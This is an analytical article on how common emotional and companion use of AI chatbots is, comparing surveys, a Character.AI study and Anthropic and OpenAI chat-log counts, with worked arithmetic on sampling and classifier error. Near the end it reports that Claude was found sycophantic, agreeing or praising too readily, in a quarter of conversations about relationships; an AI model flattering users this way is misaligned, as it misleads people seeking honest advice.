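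*People are relying on AI for emotional support*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that 42.8 percent of about 1,058 people in 70 countries used AI at least weekly for emotional support or personal issues. The survey averaged only 15 respondents per country, too few to estimate use in any one country. Its figure is also more than five times the 8 percent of UK adults who told Kirk and colleagues that they used AI weekly for company or support. The broader phrase "personal issues" and differences between countries may explain some of the gap, but its size raises the suspicion that CIP's respondents were unusually heavy users of AI.

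### Teenagers compared with adults

Most of the figures above can't be used to check whether teenagers use chatbots for company more than adults do, as many people assume, because the questions differ. The most similar questions come from American surveys that mention friendship or romance.

| Group | Wording | Friend | Romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 13 to 17, 2025 (Common Sense Media) | Use or view AI companions as a friend or best friend; for romantic or flirtatious interactions | 9% | 8% |
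| Ages 18 to 28, 2026 (EMARKETER) | Have used AI as a friend; see it as a romantic partner | 23% | 10% |
| Adult internet users, 2026 (Newsday) | Consider the chatbot they use most often a friend | about 9% | not in the comparison |

Teenagers don't stand out in either column. The 23 percent for young adults may be high partly because using AI as a friend even once counts, and the adult surveys took place about a year after the teen one. But for teenagers to stand out, these differences would have to be hiding a large lead, and there is no sign of one in the figures.

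About 10 percent of adults linked their use to loneliness, compared with 4 percent of teens, but the question format probably explains the difference. Teens could choose up to three reasons for using companions from a list, and many who sometimes felt less lonely when using them would have picked fun and curiosity first. Adults only had to agree with a statement about what they sometimes did.

RAND's surveys are more useful for measuring emotional use because everyone from 12 to 21 answered the same question. In both surveys, the share who had asked a chatbot for advice or help when upset rose with age. In the second survey, it was 19 percent among 15- to 17-year-olds and 25 percent among 18- to 21-year-olds. That gap is barely larger than sampling error could produce, but the older group also had the higher share in the first survey, so emotional use seems to keep rising after 18.

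Emotional and companion use of chatbots falls later in life. In the Elon and Washington Post survey, nearly 40 percent of adults under 50 qualified as AI companion users, compared with 27 percent overall. If about half of adult internet users are under 50, only about 15 percent of the older half would have qualified. Among regular chatbot users in Britain, the odds of turning to a chatbot for support were 26 percent lower for each extra decade of age. Starting from 31 percent at the average age of 47, that implies roughly half of regular users aged 20 and fewer than one in five aged 70.

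Some of this difference comes from how much people use AI at all. Florida Politics' *How U.S. adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling* reports that 74 percent of adults under 30 used AI to find information at least some of the time, compared with 60 percent of all adults. The British decline with age is harder to explain that way, because everyone in that comparison uses chatbots at least weekly.

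Teenagers probably use chatbots for company or comfort more than people over 50 do, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they do so more than people in their twenties, and RAND's results suggest that younger teens do so less. The United States has roughly twelve adults for every person aged 13 to 17, so even if teenagers were twice as likely as adults to treat a chatbot as a friend, about six in seven of the people who did so would be adults.

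Gallup surveyed people aged 15 to 22, so it could settle part of the question by reporting companion use separately for those under 18 and those 18 or older. This would compare teenagers with young adults within each country.

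## Character.AI users: three measures of the same people

The surveys so far used different questions and different respondents, so differences in wording are mixed up with differences in who answered. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, avoided this by measuring companion use in three ways in one group. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with characters they or other users have invented.

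- Asked for their primary use of the chatbots, 11.8 percent chose companionship.
- Asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots freely, 51.1 percent used words such as "friend" or "partner".
- Of the 237 participants who donated chats, 4,664 sessions in all, 92.9 percent reportedly had at least one conversation classified as companionship.

Participants came from Prolific, had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked to at least three characters. Half had used it for more than a year. Therefore, none of the three measures is an estimate for the public.

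### One answer or several

The first question was "What is your primary use for character chatbots?" Participants chose one answer from productivity, entertainment, curiosity, a social or relational use (which Zhang and colleagues call companionship) and "other".

If companionship means the same thing in all three measures, the question about main use must give the lowest estimate, because it leaves out the many people who use chatbots for company but mainly for something else. For example, a man who spends most evenings on a fantasy quest with a wizard character, and tells it about his divorce on Sundays, can give only one answer, probably entertainment.

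The second question asked participants to describe their relationship "in a few keywords (e.g., friend, system, partner, tool)". Two of the four examples are companionship words, and someone without a strong view could copy one. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then sorted the keywords by use, and 41.4 percent of participants counted under more than one use. The researchers instructed the model to classify "tool" and "system" as productivity but gave no rule for "partner" on its own, which could mean a boyfriend or a co-writer. They didn't test the question without examples, so it is unknown how much the examples added to the 51.1 percent.

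Most of the gap between 11.8 and 51.1 percent comes from people with another main use. Of the participants who did not choose companionship, 46.8 percent still used a companionship word. As a share of the whole sample, that is

0.882 × 0.468 = 0.413, or about 41 percent.

The other 10 points of the 51 come from people who did choose companionship. They made up 11.8 percent of the sample, so about one in six of them must have described the chatbot in other terms, even though logically everyone who chose companionship should be among the 51 percent.

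Another item in the questionnaire implies a figure above both. It asked how many chatbots participants felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters, with answers from 1 ("none") to 6 ("nine or more"). The mean was 2.89 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, was 1.42. By a standard result in probability, Cantelli's inequality, the share who answered "none" can't have been larger than

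1.42² / (1.42² + 1.89²) = 0.36,

where 1.89 is the distance from the mean down to 1. At least 64 percent of participants therefore felt they could confide in one or more chatbots. Feeling able to confide isn't the same as doing it, but the item comes closer to emotional use than the primary-use question does. Zhang and colleagues used it only as one part of a scale of how intensively people used chatbots.

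### Donated chats

Chat logs don't depend on how people describe themselves, but they cover only the people who chose to donate them, about one in five participants. Donors had to install a browser extension, export their chats and upload the file, for $20 on top of the $4 for the survey. They could remove passages and choose which conversations to share, so Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account, wrongly calls the transcripts "complete".

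Donors were more comfortable disclosing personal matters to chatbots than other participants were. They were also more often single, had used Character.AI for longer and had lower well-being. Companionship was therefore probably more common in their chats than in other participants' chats. Embarrassment may have reduced this difference, if donors held back their most intimate conversations. According to the paper's text, donors also used chatbots more intensively, but its regression table shows the opposite.

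Two language models then labelled each session. Llama 3-70B summarised the user's purpose in at most two sentences, and GPT-4o used only that summary to pick one of four categories: productivity, entertainment, companionship or curiosity. Sessions averaged about 100 messages, but each got only one label. If a long role-played sword fight ended with ten messages about the user's real loneliness, the summary might have left the loneliness out.

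Role-play is a bigger problem, because so much of what people do on Character.AI is fiction. The instructions define companionship as treating the chatbot as a personal, human means of interaction, and entertainment as using it for fun. They don't mention role-play, and where a summary gave no clear purpose, GPT-4o had to infer the most likely category. In one published summary, a prince and a goblin girl who have swapped bodies have a romantic conversation. In another, which the researchers give as an example of emotional support, the user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict. This user seems more likely to be playing a character in a war story than asking for help with a real problem.

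For the free descriptions, the researchers listed "roleplay partner" as an entertainment term. The same love story could therefore count as entertainment when the user described it and as companionship when GPT-4o classified the summary. Human annotators agreed with 93 percent of the session labels on average, which suggests that obvious mistakes were rare. This agreement doesn't settle whether fiction should count as companionship, since annotators using the same definition as the model could count it too.

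#### At least one session

The log figure also rises with the number of sessions a person donates. If each session has a 10 percent chance of being companionship, independently of the others, the chance that a donor has at least one among *n* sessions is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

That gives 10 percent for someone who donated one session, 41 percent for five sessions and 88 percent for twenty, about the average number donated here. Labelling errors accumulate in the same way. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled 3 in 100 non-companionship sessions as companionship, 46 percent of donors with twenty non-companionship sessions would have at least one mislabelled.

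Like a survey question about whether someone has "ever" confided in a character, the log figure doesn't show how often a donor did so. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their analysis of well-being by using the proportion of each donor's sessions that were for companionship.

An early version of the paper, titled *The Rise of AI Companions* but unrelated to Elon University's report of that name, seems to present percentages of people as percentages of sessions. It reports that 80.3 percent of donated sessions involved seeking emotional and social support, and 68.0 percent romantic role-play. Its table gives the shares for six topics to two decimal places, and each corresponds to a whole number of that version's 244 donors: 80.33 percent is 196 people, for example, and 68.03 percent is 166. Only about one in forty two-decimal percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 244,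 so six matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The 80 percent is therefore almost certainly the share of *donors* with at least one such session. The share of sessions could be far lower. But Stanford HAI reported in August 2026 that more than 80 percent of the donated sessions revolved around seeking support.

### Two percentages that cannot both be right

The paper also reports that, among users who did not name companionship as their primary use, 47.8 percent had at least one companionship conversation. This doesn't fit with 92.9 percent of all donors having one. Even if every donor who named companionship had such a conversation, the share of donors who named it, *x*, would have to satisfy

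*x* + 0.478(1 − *x*) = 0.929,

which makes *x* about 86 percent, or 205 of the 237 donors. But only 11.8 percent of the 1,131 participants named companionship, which is at most 134 people. If all 134 had donated, the overall figure could still have reached only 77 percent.

The 92.9 percent most likely describes only the donors who named companionship as their primary use. People who named it were as likely to donate as those who didn't, so about 11.8 percent of the 237 donors, or 28 people, should have named it. Twenty-six of 28 is 92.9 percent, and 100 of the other 209 is 47.8 percent. No whole number of people out of 237, or out of the earlier 244, gives 92.9 percent. If so, 126 of the 237 donors, or 53 percent, had at least one companionship conversation, almost the same as the share of participants who used a companionship word.

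That fit is good evidence but not confirmation. The topic figures complicate it, because 80 percent of donors apparently had a session about emotional and social support. Both can be true if GPT-4o labelled many emotional role-plays as entertainment, but the published methods don't include the counts needed to check this. Until Zhang and colleagues publish them, there isn't enough evidence to quote the 92.9 percent as a share of all donors.

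### How the measure changes the finding on harm

Participants rated six statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers into a well-being score. The table gives results from the early version of the paper, with one row for each measure of companionship. The second and third columns show how much the link between companionship and well-being changed as people used chatbots more intensively or were more willing to disclose personal matters.

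| Measure of companionship | Link with well-being | Change with intensity | Change with self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary use | −0.47 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Free description | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Proportion of donated sessions | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | no usable result |

All three measures link companionship to lower well-being. People who named it as their primary use scored about half a point lower than others of the same age, sex, relationship status and intensity of use. The gap was about a third of a point for people who used a companionship word. The size of the sessions result isn't directly comparable, because that measure is a proportion rather than a yes or no.

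The further claims depend on the measure. One of the paper's headings reads "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being", and only the primary-use measure gives that claim any significant support. Even there, the heading overstates the result. Among people with another primary use, well-being was 0.29 points *higher* for each unit of intensity. Among people who came mainly for company, it was

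0.29 − 0.30 = −0.01,

which is no change at all. The gap between the groups widened because the others did better. Under the free-description measure, people who used a companionship word had higher well-being the more intensively they used chatbots, by 0.29 points for each unit of intensity, against 0.28 for everyone else.

The evidence is stronger for self-disclosure, since greater willingness to disclose did go with lower well-being among people who came mainly for company (0.07 − 0.38 = −0.31). But again, only the primary-use measure shows a significant difference in this relationship between them and other users.

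The measure also affects who seems to turn to chatbots for company. People with fewer close friends and relatives were significantly more likely to name companionship as their primary use. The link was too weak to be significant in the free descriptions and absent in the donated sessions, though the latter result is uncertain because few people donated. The primary-use question probably picks out people who have little company elsewhere, while the free descriptions also include cheerful users who call the chatbot a "friend" without meaning much by it. A study looking for harm is therefore most likely to find evidence of it with the primary-use question, even though that question gives the lowest estimate of companion use.

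The intensity scale includes a question about whether people are proud to tell others that they use character chatbots, as well as time spent. Proud people may well be happier, so the positive link between intensity and well-being doesn't show that longer use is good for anyone. And because the survey took place at a single point in time, unhappiness may have led people to seek company from chatbots, rather than that company making them unhappy.

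### One year later

A follow-up can at least show what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users recruited in the same way and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Most of the others couldn't be contacted because they had left Prolific. At the start, those who came back had lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't, and the researchers tried to correct for these differences statistically.

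The researchers changed the main question between the two surveys. The first asked people for their one primary use of Character.AI. The second asked people to rate how much they used it for each purpose, because so many had turned out to have several uses. The new question is better, but the researchers warn that the change limits comparison over time.

The free-description question stayed the same. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number describing companionship rose from 173 to 217, or from 52 to 66 percent. That rise leaves out the 108 people who had stopped, so it may overstate how attached people became. If they are counted as no longer having a companion, the later share is 217 of 439, or 49 percent. People who described a chatbot as a companion at the start were no more or less likely to keep using it, so the starting share for all 439 was probably also close to 52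 percent. The same answers can therefore show a rise of 13 points among those who stayed or a slight fall among everyone followed up.

Companionship at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, by either measure, once the researchers had allowed for initial well-being. They did find a tiny indirect link of −0.02 standard deviations. People who described companionship at the start tended to describe it again later, and those who described it later had lower well-being. Intensity had a similar link of −0.03, although more intensive use had gone with *higher* well-being in the first study.

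Zhang and colleagues also found that people who described companionship in the second survey spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact. But they measured contact only in the second survey, along with the chatbot use and well-being it is supposed to link. Someone who moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and then turned to Character.AI would fit the same pattern. Measuring in-person contact in the first survey as well would have shown whether it fell after people turned to a chatbot for companionship or was already low.

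### A product's name and its use

A definition by product would count all 1,131 participants in the first study as companion users, including those who only wanted a writing partner.

In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) compared a companion app, Replika, with a general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT. They surveyed 101 users of each, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users at length. As they expected, ChatGPT users leaned towards practical tasks and Replika users towards social and emotional ones. But some people used Replika as a writing assistant or ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Users of both valued the same things, such as personalised replies, constant availability and patience.

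The product therefore influences how people use it but doesn't determine how any one person does. The study can't show how common the crossover is, because the researchers looked for heavy users, partly in online groups devoted to each chatbot. Earlier research that Manoli and colleagues cite suggests that about a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion, while about a tenth of Replika users have practical purposes. If those shares are roughly right, more people would be using ChatGPT as a companion than Replika, because ChatGPT has a far larger audience.

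Pew found that 9 percent of American teens use Character.AI, which is a good estimate of how many use the product. Nobody has checked whether those teens resemble the adults in the Character.AI study. If they did, about 1 percent of all teens would use it mainly for company, and nearly 5 percent would describe a character with a word like "friend".

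## Company studies of chat logs

Chatbot companies already hold their users' chats, whereas the researchers who studied Character.AI had to pay people to share theirs. Two companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have counted what people talk about. Their figures for emotional and companion use run from 0.03 to 6 percent, well below most survey estimates. But few of these figures are comparable with a survey's share of all teens or all adults, because some are shares of conversations, some of messages and some of the people active in one week.

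### The newest counts

The largest recent count comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic drew a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000, apparently one per person. Of these, 37,657 sought personal guidance:

37,657 / 639,000 = 0.059, or about 6 percent.

A conversation counted as guidance if someone asked what they specifically should do in their personal life, for example with a question beginning "Should I…?". Of these conversations, 27 percent were about health and wellness, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent personal finance. Guidance about relationships therefore made up about 0.7 percent of the 639,000 conversations.

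The 6 percent is about twice the 2.9 percent that Anthropic reported for emotional conversations in 2025, but the two studies counted different kinds of conversations, so the figures don't show that emotional use doubled. The 2026 study included conversations in which someone asked, for example, whether to pay off a credit card before a car loan, which the 2025 study would have left out. It included a conversation in which someone told Claude they hadn't spoken to anyone all week only if they also asked what to do about it. Anthropic also used a newer model to sort the conversations in the 2026 study.

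OpenAI has better data for measuring change. In February 2026 it began a regular series called Signals, which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends to September. According to OpenAI's guide to the first release, the company classifies 100,000 messages from each month, using the same instructions as a large study it published in 2025. That study had a category for relationships and personal reflection, but in Signals OpenAI merges it with greetings, small talk, games and role-play into a topic called "self-expression". People outside OpenAI therefore can't tell whether a rise in self-expression comes from more messages about relationships and personal reflection or from other uses, such as games.

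OpenAI doesn't seem to need the merged self-expression category to protect privacy. It adds random noise to its totals so that nobody can work out anything about a particular message, and the amount of noise depends on how many totals one message can affect. Splitting self-expression into three wouldn't require more noise, because each message would still fall into a single category. A topic with 2 percent of messages would have about 2,000 a month, and OpenAI already publishes topic figures for individual US states, which must rest on far fewer messages.

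The series shows a steady fall in work-related messages on consumer accounts between July 2024 and December 2025, as Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports. "Personal" in that headline only means outside work, so it covers recipes as well as break-ups.

### Four counts from 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the first of the large studies, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025). The researchers automatically searched over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, surveyed over 4,000 users and ran a 28-day trial with close to 1,000 people. Much of the work concerned ChatGPT's voice mode. Their main finding on prevalence was that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues.

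Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) appeared three months later. Anthropic searched about 4.5 million conversations for "affective" ones, in which people turned to Claude for emotional or psychological needs such as advice about other people, coaching, counselling, company or romantic role-play. It found 131,484 and reported the share as 2.9 percent. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1 percent. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic or sexual role-play, so the last figure partly reflects the product's rules.

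In September 2025, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of messages, or about 49 million a day based on the total of 2.6 billion reported by Harvard Gazette (2025). An article in Harvard Business Review had recently named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it relied on posts in online forums such as Reddit, where people are more likely to describe getting a chatbot's help with a divorce than with a spreadsheet.

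The fourth count covers the most serious cases and comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which introduced changes to the model made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that, in a given week, an estimated 0.15 percent of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15 percent expressed suicidal intent and 0.07 percent showed signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is at least 1.2 million people.

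### How a company counts chats that nobody reads

Both companies want to learn what people discuss without having employees read private conversations, so a language model does the reading. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describe its method, which works like this:

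1. Anthropic draws a random sample. For the 2025 study it took 4,459,238 conversations from Free and Pro accounts, all from April 6 to 18.
2. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, and a model answers them for every conversation. In 2025 the model was Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first question was whether the conversation mainly produced content, such as a cover letter or a short story. Another asked which of six emotional categories applied, or "other".
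3. A program adds up the answers to multiple-choice questions. Where the answers are free text, it groups similar ones together, and Claude writes a name and short description for each group.
4. The program drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, because a very small group might identify someone.
5. Researchers receive the descriptions and the counts, but never the conversations.

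OpenAI, by contrast, strips out identifying details first and then labels single messages, showing the model the earlier conversation for context. It weights the messages so that busier days count for proportionally more, and adds the noise at the end. By OpenAI's formula, the noise should come to no more than a few dozen messages in a monthly sample of 100,000, which makes little difference for a topic with 2,000 messages.

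The privacy protections prevent anyone from reading the conversations behind a total that looks odd. Anthropic checked its labels on conversations from people who had agreed to share them, for instance by sending feedback. Someone who sends feedback about bad code may not have much in common with someone who writes to Claude about a dead parent.

### Instructions as question wording

The instructions a model receives influence the result of a log study just as question wording influences the result of a survey.

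OpenAI's instructions for classifying messages show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of categories. Their examples of relationships and personal reflection include "Im feeling worried" and "what should I do for my 10th anniversary?" The instructions put "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under games and role-play, "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" under greetings and chitchat, and "Give me tips for reducing stress" under health, fitness, beauty and self-care. The 1.9 percent figure for relationships and personal reflection is a fair estimate of how many messages concern relationships and feelings, but a poor estimate of companion use, because it excludes the clearest request for a companion among OpenAI's examples.

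The response format also affects estimates from chat logs. OpenAI limited its model to one label per message, much as the Character.AI users had to name one primary use. Anthropic allowed several labels per conversation, and in every category except sexual role-play, most conversations were also labeled as interpersonal advice. If Anthropic had allowed only one label, some conversations it counted as companionship would presumably have been counted as advice instead.

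Anthropic's question about content creation works as a filter question. The researchers had good reason to add it, because they had found many "coaching" conversations that were really advertisements for coaching businesses. But it might also wrongly exclude a widow who asks Claude to write letters in her late husband's voice, if her request is mistaken for fiction writing. Anthropic also excluded role-play with fewer than four messages from the user, much as a survey might exclude people who had tried a companion only once.

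Some of the precautions are also used in surveys. Anthropic shuffled the order of the categories, as Pew did with its list of eight uses. Anthropic also warns researchers against questions that force an answer. If they ask for each user's attitude to running, the model will assign one to everybody, and may label someone as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations. Common Sense Media had a similar problem when teens who had never used an AI companion rated how satisfying the conversations were.

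Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside teams studied Claude conversations. The company acknowledges in it that its tool is "sensitive to a question's wording". The teams first tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude. Anthropic threw out all results from one question because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had distorted them.

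Unlike surveys, log studies don't need a split-ballot experiment to measure the effect of wording, because a model can apply both versions of a question to every conversation.

Anthropic came close to doing this in 2025. On a sample of 116,015 conversations, none of them content creation, it also asked the model a broad yes-or-no question about whether the conversation was emotionally significant to the user. Of the conversations that got a yes, 86 percent already belonged to one of the six emotional categories. The other 14 percent often involved medical questions, dreams or poems. Adding them would raise the number of emotional conversations by at most

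0.14 / 0.86 = 0.16, or 16 percent,

which takes the 2.9 percent to no more than about 3.4. That is a much smaller effect than the differences between surveys. But the same model answered both questions, so anything it tends to overlook, such as distress that a user only hints at, would be missing from both answers.

### From conversations to people

The formula used above for the donated Character.AI chats also works here. If a share *q* of conversations are emotional and spread evenly over users, the share of users with at least one emotional conversation among *n* is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

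Dividing 131,484 by 4,459,238 gives a *q* of 0.0295. If each conversation independently had that chance of being emotional, 26 percent of users would have at least one emotional conversation after 10 conversations each, and 59 percent would after 30. If instead all the emotional conversations came from people who discuss nothing else and use Claude as often as everyone else, those people would be 2.9 percent of users, however long Anthropic collected data.

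| Who has the emotional conversations | Share of users with at least one in 10 | Share with at least one in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 26% | 59% |
| One user in ten | 10% | 10% |
| Only people who discuss nothing else | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The share would be even lower, at 0.6 percent of users, if the people who discuss nothing else also had five times as many conversations as others. The same count of conversations could therefore come from fewer than 1 percent of users or from more than half of them.

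Anthropic did not analyse its data by user, but it reports that no emotional category had more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. It takes this to mean that a few heavy users did not drive the results, but adds that such users may still exist. They could, because a random sample includes only some of each person's conversations. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in twenty, people could each have had about six companionship conversations in those 13 days, and those who appeared in the sample would average about 1.15. If it sampled one in a hundred, they could each have had nearly thirty. Without the sampling rate, readers can infer little from the 1.15 figure about how concentrated the behaviour is.

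OpenAI's October figures are more useful because they count one behaviour in two units. DIGIT, a technology news site, gives the signs of emotional attachment as 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages. In mid-2025, about 700 million people a week were sending 2.6 billion messages a day, which works out at 26 messages per person per week. If the attachment messages were spread evenly, the share of users who sent at least one in a week would be

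1 − (1 − 0.0003)²⁶ = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

OpenAI found about a fifth as many users sending emotional messages as there would be if each had sent only one, so these users averaged about five in the week. This agrees with the finding by Phang and colleagues that few users account for much of the emotional use. These users need not talk to ChatGPT all day, because one upsetting evening could easily produce five messages.

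The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what share of users might account for the 1.9 percent. If messages about relationships or feelings were spread evenly, 39 percent of users would send one each week. If they came in clusters of about five per person, as the attachment messages did, the share would be nearer 9 or 10 percent. This is a guess, because messages about an anniversary may cluster quite differently from messages about being in love with ChatGPT. Still, it is close to the 8 percent of UK adults who told Kirk and colleagues that they used AI weekly for company or emotional support. The low percentages in company logs are therefore not evidence that people exaggerate in surveys.

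The share of users who show attachment also depends on the reference period. If 0.15 percent show it in any given week, the share for the whole year could be anywhere from 0.15 percent, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8 percent, if they are different people each week. The first would be a small group with a lasting problem and the second a larger group with a passing experience, and the two call for different kinds of help.

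The share of people who have "ever" done something can also grow just because they use the product more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If emotional conversations were spread evenly across Claude users, going from 10 conversations each to 15 would raise the share of users with at least one emotional conversation from 26 to 36 percent, with no change in the chance that any one conversation was emotional.

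OpenAI measured those tasks by following individual accounts and sorting their messages into 53 categories. If one category covers relationships and feelings, as one did in the 2025 study, OpenAI could count how many people had ever sent such a message and how many sent one in most weeks. Either count would be more useful to compare with surveys than another figure for the share of messages.

### What classifier error does to a small percentage

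A classifier's sensitivity is the share of emotional conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. When a behaviour is rare, specificity matters far more because there are many more ordinary conversations that the classifier could flag by mistake.

Suppose that 1 percent of conversations are emotional, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. It flags

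0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.029, or about 2.9 percent.

The count is nearly three times too high, and about two in three flagged conversations are false alarms, though the classifier is right almost 98 percent of the time. Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the damage with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

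With the unrounded observed share of 0.0288, this gives 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, the 1 percent we started with.

The result happens to match the 2.9 percent share Anthropic published, but some of that share could be false alarms. Anthropic does not report the sensitivity or specificity of its procedure. If the sensitivity is 90 percent, the true share depends on the specificity as follows.

| Specificity | True share if Anthropic observed 2.95% |
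|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3% |
| 99.5% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 2.2% |
| 98% | 1.1% |

The specificity can't be much below 97 percent, because false alarms alone would then exceed everything Anthropic flagged.

Three human raters labelled 100 conversations for comparison, and they agreed with Claude on the type of emotional conversation 84.3 percent of the time. That figure doesn't belong in the formula because it combines misses, false alarms and disagreements about which emotional category applied. If it were the specificity, Anthropic would have flagged far more than 3 percent of conversations. A sample of 100 is also too small to estimate specificity. Even if raters had found no false alarms in 100 ordinary conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 percent, enough to account for the whole result. Distinguishing a specificity of 98 percent from one of 99.5 percent takes thousands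 of checked conversations.

None of this shows that the 2.9 percent is too high. The content question removed many likely false alarms before the model sorted the rest, and the classifier may also have missed many relevant conversations. A few misclassified conversations matter much more to a category with less than 0.1 percent of conversations than to the total. For example, Anthropic notes that a group of conversations it had labelled romantic role-play, about how to "navigate and optimize romantic relationship dynamics", may have been people asking for advice.

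OpenAI's weekly figures concern even rarer behaviour. If a classifier caught 90 percent of the users who were attached to ChatGPT and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest, the estimate would be roughly 0.15 percent when the true share was 0.05 percent. Since people send about 26 messages a week, one mistaken flag in every 26,000 messages would be enough to wrongly flag one user in a thousand.

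Classification errors distort a trend less than a single estimate if the classifier stays the same, for the same reason that a flawed survey question can still show change. OpenAI kept its 2025 instructions for the launch of Signals, but the merged category wastes this opportunity to track change. Anthropic changed the question, the categories and the model between its two studies.

The free-text groups are even less suited to measuring prevalence. Anthropic tells researchers that the model tends to describe groups by their most worrying members, so ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to estimate how common something is and free-text groups to find out what each category contains.

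### Conversations missing from the logs

The logs leave out teenagers, the group that most of the surveys were about. Claude is only for adults, and OpenAI excludes from its data anyone with a declared age under 18. Teenagers who gave a false age are still in the data but are counted as adults. The companies' published counts therefore can't confirm or contradict Pew's figure of 12 percent of teens. Records from young people's own phones are a better source.

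Other companies' products are missing too, including every companion app. Claude attracts people who want help with work, so a low share of emotional use there is weak evidence about ChatGPT and no evidence about Replika. The donated chats showed that social and emotional conversation is much more common on Character.AI. Both companies also sell other businesses access to their models, but they leave that traffic out of these counts. Their figures for emotional use therefore exclude conversations on any companion app that runs on one of their models.

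OpenAI (2026) excludes users who have opted out of having their chats used for training. Emotional use may be more common among these users, since a person who discusses an affair or a suicide attempt has more reason to opt out than one who asks for pasta recipes. A company may also no longer hold deleted chats when it draws a sample, and people probably don't delete chats at random.

The classifier also doesn't process every part of the remaining conversations. Anthropic's 2025 study ignored files and attachments, so if someone uploaded screenshots of a quarrel with her boyfriend and typed only "thoughts?", the model would have had very little to classify. The study covered only text, though OpenAI had found that emotional topics were more common in voice conversations.

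Logs also can't show what someone does away from the chatbot. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22 percent of people who asked for guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The other 78 percent may have had no other support or may not have mentioned it. Researchers can ask about this in a survey, so surveys are a better way to find out whether chatbots are replacing support from other people.

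### Companies measuring themselves

Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, says of the companies' usage data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it," in Guo's MIT Technology Review article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. The researchers Guo interviewed think companies release only what they want the public to see.

The companies have an interest in the results. OpenAI faces a group of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, which a court recently combined into a single proceeding, so a low estimate of emotional dependence would benefit it. But its advertising business could gain from evidence that people use ChatGPT for more of their personal lives. A company can serve either interest without falsifying a number, by choosing which category to publish, which to merge with small talk, and whether to headline the share of conversations or the share of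 people. Anthropic opened its 2025 findings by saying that emotional conversations are "relatively rare", which is true as a share of conversations, but the share of people who have them is unknown.

Both companies have also published unflattering results. OpenAI's figures imply that more than a million people a week express suicidal intent to its chatbot. Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic, agreeing or praising too readily, in 25 percent of conversations about relationships. Both companies have released the full instructions they used to categorise conversations, so readers can see that OpenAI counts a request for an AI girlfriend as a game. Survey organisations, by contrast, rarely publish what respondents took a question to mean.

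In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, write their own questions and gave each team results from about 250,000 conversations. The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that could help people misuse Claude, and the teams may publish whatever they find. Anthropic withheld or edited groups containing less than 5 percent of the conversations in each study and released the rest publicly.

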